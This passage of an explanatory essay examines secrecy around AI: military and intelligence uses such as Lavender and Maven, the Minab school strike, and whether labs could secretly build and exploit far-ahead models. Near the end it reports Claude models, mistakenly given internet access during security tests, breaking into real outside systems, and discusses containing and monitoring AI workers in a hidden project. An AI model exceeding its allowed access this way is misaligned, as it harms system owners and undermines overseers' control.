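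Fortune also revealed that the contractor had used generative AI to summarise the evidence for possible criminal cases, three years before ChatGPT came out. The DIA had left this out in 2019, and the public learned of it almost five years after learning of the project. The technique was not secret, since OpenAI had announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, but almost nobody would have guessed that such software was already summarising evidence about suspects.

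The DIA risked little by announcing Sable Spear. Nearly everyone approves of catching fentanyl dealers, and the AI worked mostly with data from the internet and the dark web, so the announcement exposed no secret source. The DIA's openness about this project is therefore weak evidence of how open it would be about others.

### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (April 2024) revealed that the Israeli army had used an AI program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine and its partner Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war that began in October 2023.

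According to the officers, Lavender learned what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had in common, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar machine. The book mentions clues such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, all of which many civilians do in a war.

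Human Rights Watch believes that the program uses "positive unlabelled learning", in which developers label some confirmed examples of what the model should find, here militants, and leave everyone else unlabelled. The model then identifies which unlabelled people resemble the militants. One of +972's sources said that the developers had counted some civil defence workers as "Hamas operatives" in the training data, which would lead the model to flag more people like them.

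Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked several hundred names by hand, found that 90% were linked to Hamas, and told staff they could rely on the list. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure it belonged to a man. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour days.

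If the 90% accuracy held for the whole list of 37,000, about 3,700 of those people had no connection to Hamas. The real number could easily be higher. The same officer said that on days without enough targets the army lowered the threshold, which brought in police officers and civil defence workers. A check made at a high threshold doesn't show how accurate the list is at a lower one. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked.

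The army denied much of this. In a statement printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the army called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that analysts had to examine every target independently.

The denial that any such tool exists is hard to believe. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave a talk at Tel Aviv University about a tool that used machine learning "for finding new terrorists", and mentioned using it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch thinks this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The claims about 20-second checks are harder to settle because they depend on what the officers told +972. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published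 by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully verify such claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

Israeli media covered the 2023 talk, and the Unit 8200 commander's book had been on sale since 2021. A close follower of the subject could therefore have known, more than a year before +972's investigation, that Israel had a machine of this kind, but not its name or how the army would use it.

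### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military plans and directs operations with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon drone-footage project that Google employees protested against in 2018. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the two countries' forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month.

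The first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab, where two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

The error began long before the war. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the analyst's tool was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and nobody corrected the entry.

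Staff at Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, entered the site into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such a list used to take staff hours, but with Maven they did much of the work in several minutes. Some of them expected Maven to flag outdated information, although investigators found no clear reason for this belief. Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths reviewed the site. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut most of those teams, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one.

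Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also reports. After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that checks the intelligence about a target for inconsistencies.

The false entry came from the database, not from Maven, and a slower process that used the same database could have led to the same attack. In 1988, long before such software, the overworked crew of an American warship made mistakes that led them to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. But Maven probably made the Minab error less likely to be caught, because it let a small staff handle far more targets than before, and some of the staff believed it was checking things it wasn't. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that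 such mistakes often come from assumptions nobody questions, and that AI can speed them up if it just copies how the military already works.

Some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Iran school strike. The press reported by early March that a preliminary review had reached the same conclusion. The full investigation had been nearly complete for months, officials told the Los Angeles Times, but the Pentagon had not released it by late November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military put off a related intelligence review.

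Almost everything the public knows about Maven's role therefore comes from anonymous officials. Some of them may prefer to blame software instead of colleagues, so their remarks about excessive trust in AI deserve some caution. The claim that the database entry was outdated is better supported, because anyone can check it against commercial satellite images.

### What Claude did

Within a week of the first strikes, NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reported that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic and Palantir had already announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. But people disagree about how much Claude did in the war.

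*Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, Money.bg's Bulgarian summary of investigations by the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude recommended targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by priority. It also reports that the whole system let about 20 people do in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. Manson and Chang's *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* is less specific. It says that Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest", which could mean anything from finished targets to buildings that someone should look at.

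It is documented that Claude was part of Maven and that the Minab school passed through Maven. Claude could plausibly have processed some information about the school, but none of these accounts establishes that it did. The idea that Claude picked the school is conjecture, and it fits poorly with the evidence that the site was already in the database as a military facility.

In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played in the strike either. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," Amodei told Bloomberg. So when a military runs a commercial model on its own classified systems, the use can be secret even from the company that built the model.

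Amodei added that a human makes the final decision, and said he believed the military had followed this principle in Iran. He may well be right, but we can infer little from this about Claude's influence. The officer who approves a strike chooses among the targets on the list, much like the analysts who hear only 500 of 100,000 calls. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a proposed target is legitimate.

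### Chatbots in intelligence work

Intelligence analysts also use ordinary language models for office work. Fortune reported that by 2024 the CIA had built Osiris, a chatbot that runs on several commercial models, and that the agency would not name their makers. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a plan to give leading AI models to all three million of its military and civilian staff, including those who work with classified material. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, citing CNN, quotes a former senior US official who described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

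British agencies have been less specific. According to about:intel, a senior GCHQ official has publicly defended the agency's use of AI as an "obligation to innovate" in the face of too much information. Outsiders can't learn from this policy statement which models GCHQ uses or what it uses them for.

In spring 2026 a chatbot's error nearly caused a confrontation between the United States and China. An analyst for US Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

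Commanders believed the report, and aircraft were already airborne and armed teams were preparing to board when officials looked at it more closely and called off the operation. CNN first reported the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" (The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026)).

The chatbot gained its influence late in the process, because the usual format made a guess look like a checked finding. It had no control over what the analyst looked at. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* also reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no common rules for catching them. The sources didn't specify how many, and any count would leave out errors that nobody caught.

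### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The public knows some of the terms on which the US military uses Claude because Anthropic and the government disagreed over them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. According to Money.bg, the Pentagon still kept using Claude in the war because it depended on the model too heavily to stop partway through.

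Anthropic sued, and the courts have so far reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

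The public learned from the dispute, rather than from an oversight body or a leaker, which uses Anthropic had tried to rule out and how much the military relied on a single commercial model. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the government's terms, as other suppliers may have done, the public would probably have learned much less.

### How long the public waited

| What came out | In use by | Public from | How it came out | Delay |
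|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET | June 2012 | May 2015 | Leaked slides | Almost 3 years |
| Sable Spear | 2019 | August 2019 | Announcement by the agency | Under 8 months |
| Sable Spear's generative AI | 2019 | May 2024 | Press report | About 5 years |
| Lavender | May 2021 | April 2024 | Officers who spoke to journalists | Almost 3 years |
| Claude's use against Iran | February 2026 | March 2026 | Press reports | Under a week |
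| The error about the Chinese ship | Spring 2026 | September 2026 | Anonymous officials | About 5 months |

These delays are fairly short compared with earlier ones. about:intel estimates that a decade or two usually passed between the start of a new kind of surveillance and public debate about it. British and American wartime codebreaking stayed largely unknown until the 1970s. Echelon, a satellite surveillance network from the 1970s, got political attention in Europe only in 2000. Mass internet surveillance began in the late 1990s but became a major issue only with Snowden's leaks in 2013.

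The table can include only known systems, so its average delay is likely too low. For example, an AI system that an agency began using in 2015 and will keep secret until 2040 has a delay of 25 years, but it can't be in the table yet. AI may still become public sooner, because agencies depend on outside companies and journalists are very interested in it.

### Two secrets from cryptography

Most of these delays concern how an agency used AI. Cryptography, the science of codes, shows that agencies can also have abilities that nobody outside them has.

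For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that, in principle, they didn't have to. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Only someone who knows the original primes can decrypt it, and finding them from their product is extremely hard. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method in 1977, and it later became a foundation of internet security.

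GCHQ was about four years ahead on public-key cryptography but kept its work secret for 24 years, until 1997. It seems to have made little use of the idea in the 1970s, so being first gave it less power than one might expect.

The other secret lasted longer. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher designed by IBM with advice from the NSA. DES scrambles a message with lookup tables called S-boxes. The designers didn't explain how they chose the numbers in the tables, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

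Around 1990 the academics Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a new way of attacking ciphers. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well, and even small changes to its S-boxes made it much weaker.

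In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, explained that IBM's team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. The NSA also knew about it, and IBM kept quiet after discussions with the agency. IBM and the NSA were therefore at least 16 years ahead of everyone else. The evidence had been public the whole time in the S-boxes, but outsiders couldn't interpret it until they had discovered the attack themselves.

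### Does AI resemble cryptography?

In the 1970s, agencies such as the NSA and GCHQ employed many of the world's best cryptographers, and a discovery like Cocks's required little more than a talented person with pen and paper. Frontier models, by contrast, need enormous amounts of compute, and companies now build the strongest ones. The CIA and the Pentagon buy models from those companies, which suggests that they don't have better ones of their own. An agency might use commercial models for routine work and keep a special one for other purposes, but there is no evidence of such a model.

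Earlier AI work by the agencies doesn't suggest a big technical lead either. The NSA's SKYNET used random forests, a method the statistician Leo Breiman had published 11 years earlier, in 2001. In 2011 a GCHQ researcher wrote that highly accurate models trained on labelled examples "had surprisingly little impact in GCHQ", according to about:intel. One difficulty is that the people agencies search for are very rare, so the agencies have few examples to learn from even when they have a lot of data.

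The agencies' advantage is their data. No company could lawfully collect the movements of 55 million Pakistani phones, and a fairly ordinary model trained on such records can do things that nobody outside the agencies can copy or test. The same is true of a commercial model with access to secret intercepts. People can try Claude at home, but they learn little from that about how well it works on material they never see.

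Secrets about AI are also harder to keep than Cocks's discovery was. Few people needed to know about his discovery, and all of them worked for governments. Maven involves Palantir's engineers, Anthropic, thousands of military users and by now several judges. They can reveal that the military uses a model and on what terms, but many of them, including the model's developer, don't know what the model did in a particular case.

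## Could a system far ahead of the public ones be built and used in secret?

Companies now build the strongest AI models, so a secret system far ahead of the public ones would most likely belong to one of them. The owner could use it to make money in markets or to build even better AI. People have argued for both possibilities, mostly by reasoning from incentives.

### Mollick's argument

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, argued in a social media post that financial markets would "almost by definition" be the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI. gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026) quotes him as writing that the first laboratory to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". Mollick thought trading with it would beat selling API access, the usual arrangement, in which customers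 connect their software to a model and pay by use.

According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic y la IA*, a Spanish summary of a newspaper column, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was asked in 2023 which commercial use of AI would be most valuable over the next five years. He named asset management and predicted that some investment fund would beat the market by an extraordinary margin.

Mollick's post is only about 50 words long and leaves most of its assumptions unstated. For the conclusion to follow, all of these have to be true:

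- A very capable AI would also be a very good trader.
- Markets are big enough for it to earn more by trading than by serving customers.
- Selling access to the model would spoil the trading.
- The company could keep the secret long enough to profit from it.

### Can a very capable AI beat the market?

Commercially available models mostly trade badly. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1, eight leading models traded American technology shares for two weeks in four separate competitions, starting each with $10,000. Together they lost about a third of their money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Given the same instructions, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen 1,418. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only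 two.

Two weeks is much too short to separate skill from luck, and the models had little of the data and software a trading firm would give them. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said language models need both to have any chance. A laboratory that hired traders and built a proper system around its best model would probably do better.

Still, great ability in one field doesn't guarantee it in another. In late 2026, Claude helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old mathematical problem. Yet HeadTopics reports that trading firms such as Jane Street and Optiver still use language models mainly to write code and automate office work, and that attempts to trade with them remain experimental. Unlike a correct proof, a sound market forecast can fail an hour later because of an earthquake.

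Even knowing the news in advance may not be enough to make money in markets. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026) describes a game in which paid players saw a newspaper's front page before the events on it happened, and bet on how markets would react. Each had 15 chances to trade. On average they broke even, and about one in six went bust. They were poor at guessing which way the market would move and even worse at deciding how much to bet. Six very successful professional traders who played the game did fairly well.

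A system better than every human at everything would, by definition, trade better than those six, though not necessarily by much, because part of every price movement comes from events that nobody can foresee. Its profit would also depend on how much money the owner could trade on a forecast before those trades moved prices enough to erase the gain.

### What a trading edge is worth

Researchers have measured how far a firm's own buying pushes up the price of shares, futures and even bitcoin, and found that the effect grows roughly with the square root of the amount traded. This is the square-root law of market impact:

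price rise ≈ σ × √q

Here σ is the share's daily volatility, or how much its price typically moves in a day, and q is the fraction of the day's trading volume that the firm buys. If σ is 2%, a firm that buys 1% of the volume pushes the price up by about 0.2%. To push it up by 0.4%, the firm would have to buy 4%.

The firm gets its first shares near the old price and its last ones at the raised price. Averaged over the whole order, the extra cost is (2/3) × σ × √q. If the model correctly forecasts that the price will rise by e, its edge, and V is the value of all trading in the share that day, then

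profit = V × q × (e − (2/3) × σ × √q)

The firm should keep buying until its own purchases have pushed the price up by e, because after that each extra share costs more than it is worth. That happens when σ × √q = e, so q = (e/σ)².

Suppose the edge is 0.5%, the volatility is 2% and investors trade $1 billion of the share a day. The best q is (0.5/2)² = 6.25%, so the firm buys $62.5 million worth. Trading costs take two-thirds of the edge, leaving a profit of 0.167%, or about $104,000 a day. At the best q, profit is V × e³ / (3σ²), so doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight, because the firm earns twice as much on each dollar and can invest four times as many dollars.

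The table also shows what the firm would earn in a 250-day trading year if it had the same edge in shares with a combined trading volume of $500 billion a day. That volume is of the same order of magnitude as the daily volume of the whole American stock market.

| Edge | Part of daily volume | Profit per day in one $1 billion stock | Profit per year across $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | $6,700 | $0.8 billion |
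| 0.5% | 6.25% | $104,000 | $13 billion |
| 1% | 25% | $833,000 | $104 billion |
| 1%, but trading at most 10% of volume | 10% | $578,000 | $72 billion |

The $104 billion figure is unreliable. The evidence for the square-root law comes mostly from orders of less than about 10% of a day's volume, and a firm that did a quarter of all trading would change how everyone else traded, so the last row stops at 10%.

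The other figures are also generous, because they leave out the cost of selling the shares again. If selling costs as much as buying, the firm with a 0.5% edge should buy only about 1.6% of the volume, and its daily profit in one stock falls from $104,000 to $26,000. The formula also treats every day separately, although a firm that bought the same share day after day would keep pushing up its price.

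Even with an edge of 0.5% in every stock, every day, a firm would keep about $1,670 of every $1 million it traded, far more than XTX, which earns less than $100.

### Does selling a model spoil the trade?

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* develops Mollick's argument more fully. It predicts that AI companies will keep their best models to themselves and build their own businesses around them. Its main example is trading, and many of these companies' employees used to work for trading firms. The essay's central claim is that the total value of a trading edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it, so two firms would together earn half as much as one would alone.

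That is the right direction, but the formula above gives a more gradual decline. Suppose two firms have the same forecast, and each places the order that earns it the most given what the other buys. Together they buy 9% of the volume, compared with 6.25% for a single firm, and earn about 86% of what the single firm would. Ten firms would together earn 29% of the single firm's profit, or roughly $3,000 a day each instead of $104,000, and a hundred would together earn 3%.

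If a company sold the same winning forecasts to a hundred traders, the traders would have almost no profit left to pay it with. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts a similar problem for AI-run hedge funds, because their simplest strategies would be nearly identical. It suggests, however, that AI companies could vary the strategies enough to keep some of the advantage.

Most other customers don't compete like this. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records loses nothing when another hospital does the same. A company that kept its model for trading would give up all revenue from such customers.

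### Trading profits and AI sales

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), or about $67 billion a year at that pace. To replace those sales by trading, Anthropic would need an edge of 1%, the only one in the table that brings in enough. It would then be making well over half of the estimated $114 billion that all non-bank trading firms took in during 2025, and much of it would come out of those firms' profits. They would notice the loss even if they couldn't tell who was causing it.

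But Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so an extra $13 billion a year from trading would help it a lot. That would cover only a small part of its computing costs, though. According to Fortune's November report on its securities filing, the company has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, with about $70 billion due within a year.

A company could also trade with its best model and sell a weaker one. It would then lose only the extra amount that customers would have paid for the best model, which makes Mollick's scenario more plausible. But customers might switch to a competitor that did sell its best model.

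Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* discusses this choice for software in general. One or two companies far ahead of the rest do best by selling their models at a high price, while several tied companies do better by selling products built on their models. A company with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in mid-2026, might gain by keeping its best model to itself and building products that competitors can't match. That would probably destroy its API revenue, and Altman has rejected the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands." The advice that a company with a long lead should sell its models is the opposite of Mollick's. Both could be right, because traders with the same model compete away each other's profits and most other users don't.

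Anthropic's behavior fits Mollick's prediction poorly. HeadTopics reports that the company's prospectus shows no secret trading laboratory and that all its revenue comes from selling AI services. A prospectus is fairly strong evidence because investors can sue over false statements in it. The economist Tyler Cowen also pointed out that Anthropic raised money by selling shares instead of borrowing at 10% or 11% a year. To Cowen, this suggests that the company doesn't expect imminent breakthroughs to reliably earn more than the interest. This inference is weaker, because Anthropic's large commitments give it good reason to avoid debt whatever it expects from its models.

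Anthropic may have decided not to compete with its customers. One company's prospectus also doesn't show what the others are doing. The essay on AI companies' profits mentions rumours, without evidence, that SSI, a laboratory that has released no product, uses its own models to trade.

### DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund

High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, was as well placed as any company to follow Mollick's plan. It already had traders, market data, brokers and a lot of chips. It used its trading profits to fund DeepSeek, which became one of China's leading AI developers and published the weights of its models for anyone to download.

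So in the best-known link between a trading firm and a frontier model, trading paid for the AI and the owner gave it away, the opposite of what Mollick described. High-Flyer evidently did not think its language models were worth more as a trading secret, or it valued something else more, such as attracting researchers.

DeepSeek is only a partial counterexample, because Mollick was writing about a superhuman AI, and DeepSeek's models were at best close to those of its American competitors. A company gives up little by publishing a model that its competitors can nearly match. High-Flyer didn't publish its trading models, which would lose value if others copied them.

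Knowing a lot about frontier AI doesn't guarantee trading profits either. The hedge fund Situational Awareness built its strategy on its founder's exceptional knowledge of what frontier models can do. It lost 67% in July 2026, and many observers blamed basic mistakes in managing the money.

### A secret intelligence explosion

A company might get more out of a secret system by using it to build the next one. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems become so good at AI research that progress speeds up enormously, until they surpass people in every important field. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a secret explosion at a company as somewhat unlikely, but plausible and worrying.

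The author concedes that AI companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones, but several things could change that. A company that mainly wants its best model for research has less need to please customers. News of rapid progress could make competitors race harder or lead a government to shut the project down or take it over. The government might also want secrecy, to keep a military advantage. A foreign state could catch up quickly by stealing the model, so the company would tighten its security, which would also limit what the public learns.

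In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar prediction. He expects the existence of such a system to stay secret for some months by default, known only to a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff. He also thinks the leaders would tell the White House, so if a whistleblower came forward later, the president would be more likely to see that person as a traitor than to see the disclosure as a reason to stop the project.

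### Could the staff keep quiet?

The system would be hard to keep secret if hundreds of people had to know about it, because AI companies' employees are not used to keeping secrets. The forum post argues that fewer people would need to know, since AI systems would do most of the work. The company could move junior researchers to other projects and leave a small team in charge of thousands of AI workers.

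The author compares this with a secret weapons project in North Korea. Its leaders might want to lock the engineers in for years, record every conversation and interrogate people regularly, but such measures are expensive and make people less productive. They cost very little with AI workers. A company can store everything an AI system reads and writes, and erase its memory afterwards. It could also use AI to watch the remaining humans for signs that they might reveal the secret.

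The post's assumption that AI systems cannot leave their workplace has proved too optimistic. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models, mistakenly connected to the internet during security tests, broke into real outside systems. If the AI workers in a secret project did the same, they could expose it.

Judging by trading firms, a company can evidently hire many talented people for work they can't discuss. G-Research, a London trading firm, has about 1,000 employees. Charles Martinez, who recruits academics for it, describes what its researchers can tell a friend at OpenAI about their work: "Yeah, I did something, but I can't tell you." The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* reports that new PhDs in the industry typically earn between $450,000 and $650,000 in their first year.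 But these firms also have to sponsor students and run academic laboratories to compete for recruits with AI companies, which offer more prestige. And although G-Research hides its methods, its existence and its line of business are public.

### Could a company hide the chips and the money?

Frontier AI needs data centres that are visible from space, but according to the forum post, one running secret AI researchers looks just like one serving a chatbot. Most of the construction would also happen before the explosion began. An outsider might work out that a company had far more computing power than its customers were using, but would need to know how many requests those customers made and how much computing each one took. A company with a secret lead could probably also run its public models on fewer chips, freeing up the rest without anyone noticing.

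The author's guesses at what an explosion would cost range from $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as the main scenario. For comparison, investors paid about $21 billion in today's money for the Channel Tunnel and $54 billion for Gorgon, a gas project. Anthropic now has $132 billion in cash and investments, more than the top of the main scenario, though in 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that a private company could find $100 billion for a project it wouldn't explain.

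Anthropic raised this money openly, however. Investors paid because they could see sales growing, and the company told them what it was trying to do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as the core business plan in the company's filing. Anthropic warns there that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Because the goal is on record, the company could hide only its progress towards it.

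### Would a leak matter?

Companies do leak information. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic told some of its 22 banks to let only four people work on the deal, but Reuters still reported many details of the draft filing weeks before its publication. According to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026), one person involved said the banks had found a way around the limit. AI Frontiers lists earlier security failures at AI companies. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, and in July 2025, a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

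But a leak would alert the public only if people believed it. The forum post's author expects that if a researcher announced online that the intelligence explosion had begun, many readers would dismiss it as more AI hype. If the explosion took only a few months, the public might not react in time. One commenter replied that a whistleblower should bring proof, such as logs of the model doing research on its own or a large number of internal messages. The author then became somewhat more optimistic about credible leaks. Another commenter suggested that a company could spread false leaks so that nobody would believe a real one, but this is pure conjecture.

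The post mentions two further obstacles without really answering them. Training a powerful model might require constant use by many customers, in which case the company would have to release something close to its best. Chinese intelligence would also probably discover the project anyway, giving the American government less reason to hide it from the American public.

The longest discussion under the post was about whether an explosion would be sudden. One commenter doubted it, expecting strong competition and cheap models that could do much of what expensive ones can. Extra intelligence would then be worth less, and nobody would have much to hide. The commenter added that if only one or two companies could manage an explosion, governments might find it fairly easy to watch them.

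Progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If a company releases a model every six months while its research gets faster, each release will be a bigger jump than the last, even though the staff have seen steady improvement. The public could fall further behind without the company changing its release schedule or deliberately hiding anything.

### How far ahead are internal models now?

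Nobody has published a direct measurement of the gap between internal and public systems. AI Frontiers gave no average for the months that leading models spend in internal use. In 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that about three to nine months pass between when a new ability first exists and when it is announced to the public. The essay on AI companies' profits estimates that open-source competitors catch up with the frontier in 6 to 12 months. If both guesses are right, a secret lead would last about as long as a lead over open-source competitors.

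A company can announce an ability long before it releases the model. OpenAI announced its gold-medal mathematics result in July 2025, long before anyone outside could use the model. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Anthropic published the result the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. In both cases the public learned quickly of an unreleased model's ability because the company wanted the credit. A company would have much less reason to announce that its model had become good at trading.

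A withheld model isn't necessarily far ahead of the public ones. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, within weeks of the cancelled date. Google also has a coding assistant, Gemini for Google, that only its own engineers can use. It differs from the public Gemini because it was trained on Google's private data, but it may be no more capable in general.

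On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay very substantial, according to Sorkin, Warner and colleagues in *Por qué Wall Street no parece preocuparse*. The company will also wait 14 days after training a major new model before using it to research better capabilities, though it can use the model for safety research immediately. iProfesional's *Anthropic frenó el entrenamiento de su próximo modelo de IA* (2026) adds that Amodei wants a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

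If six weeks is a very substantial delay inside the company, then a system several months ahead of the public ones is a long way ahead. A 14-day wait would still leave most of a three-to-nine-month gap in which an unreleased model could help build its successor. A 90-day wait would cover all of a three-month gap, but only a third of a nine-month one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about the pace of progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

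The faster AI improves, the more progress the same delay hides. The table combines METR's estimate with Kokotajlo's range. It also includes a tenfold speed-up, which nobody has observed, to show what an intelligence explosion might do.

| Time a model stays internal | Hidden progress at the earlier pace | At twice that pace | At ten times that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 2.5 years' worth |
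| 9 months | 9 months' worth | 1.5 years' worth | 7.5 years' worth |

At twice the earlier pace, the public could therefore be behind by as much as what used to be a year and a half of progress, even if no company keeps its models private for longer than before. This inference rests on one guess and one estimate. METR's figure covers only one company and the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, so progress on open-ended work such as trading or planning research may have sped up less.

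Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. The public can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't check how METR reached it. METR also found that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration, so anyone who relied on that report would have underestimated the company's pace.

The redactions are weak evidence of a secret system far beyond the public ones. METR saw the redacted material and still estimated a speed-up of about two, far short of an explosion. That estimate could be too low if Anthropic also withheld data from METR, but nobody has produced evidence that it did. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is also plausible, because a research method that doubles the pace of progress would be very valuable to a competitor. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing,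 Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

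## What harm does the hiding itself add?

A faulty AI system can do damage whether or not outsiders know it exists, so much of the harm from a hidden system may have nothing to do with the hiding. The part that does is a difference:

harm added by hiding = harm if the system is hidden − harm if it is known

Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects 1,000 loan applicants a month. If the bank publishes the model and outsiders find the fault after two months, 2,000 people are wrongly rejected. If the bank keeps the model secret and its own staff need a year to find the fault, 12,000 are. Secrecy adds 10,000 wrong rejections to the 2,000 that would have happened anyway. Secrecy can also prevent more harm than it adds, for example if fraudsters would have used the published model to steal from the bank.

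The harm of hiding a system depends on who would otherwise have known about it. A regulator who can read the bank's files may find the fault as quickly as the public would, without helping fraudsters.

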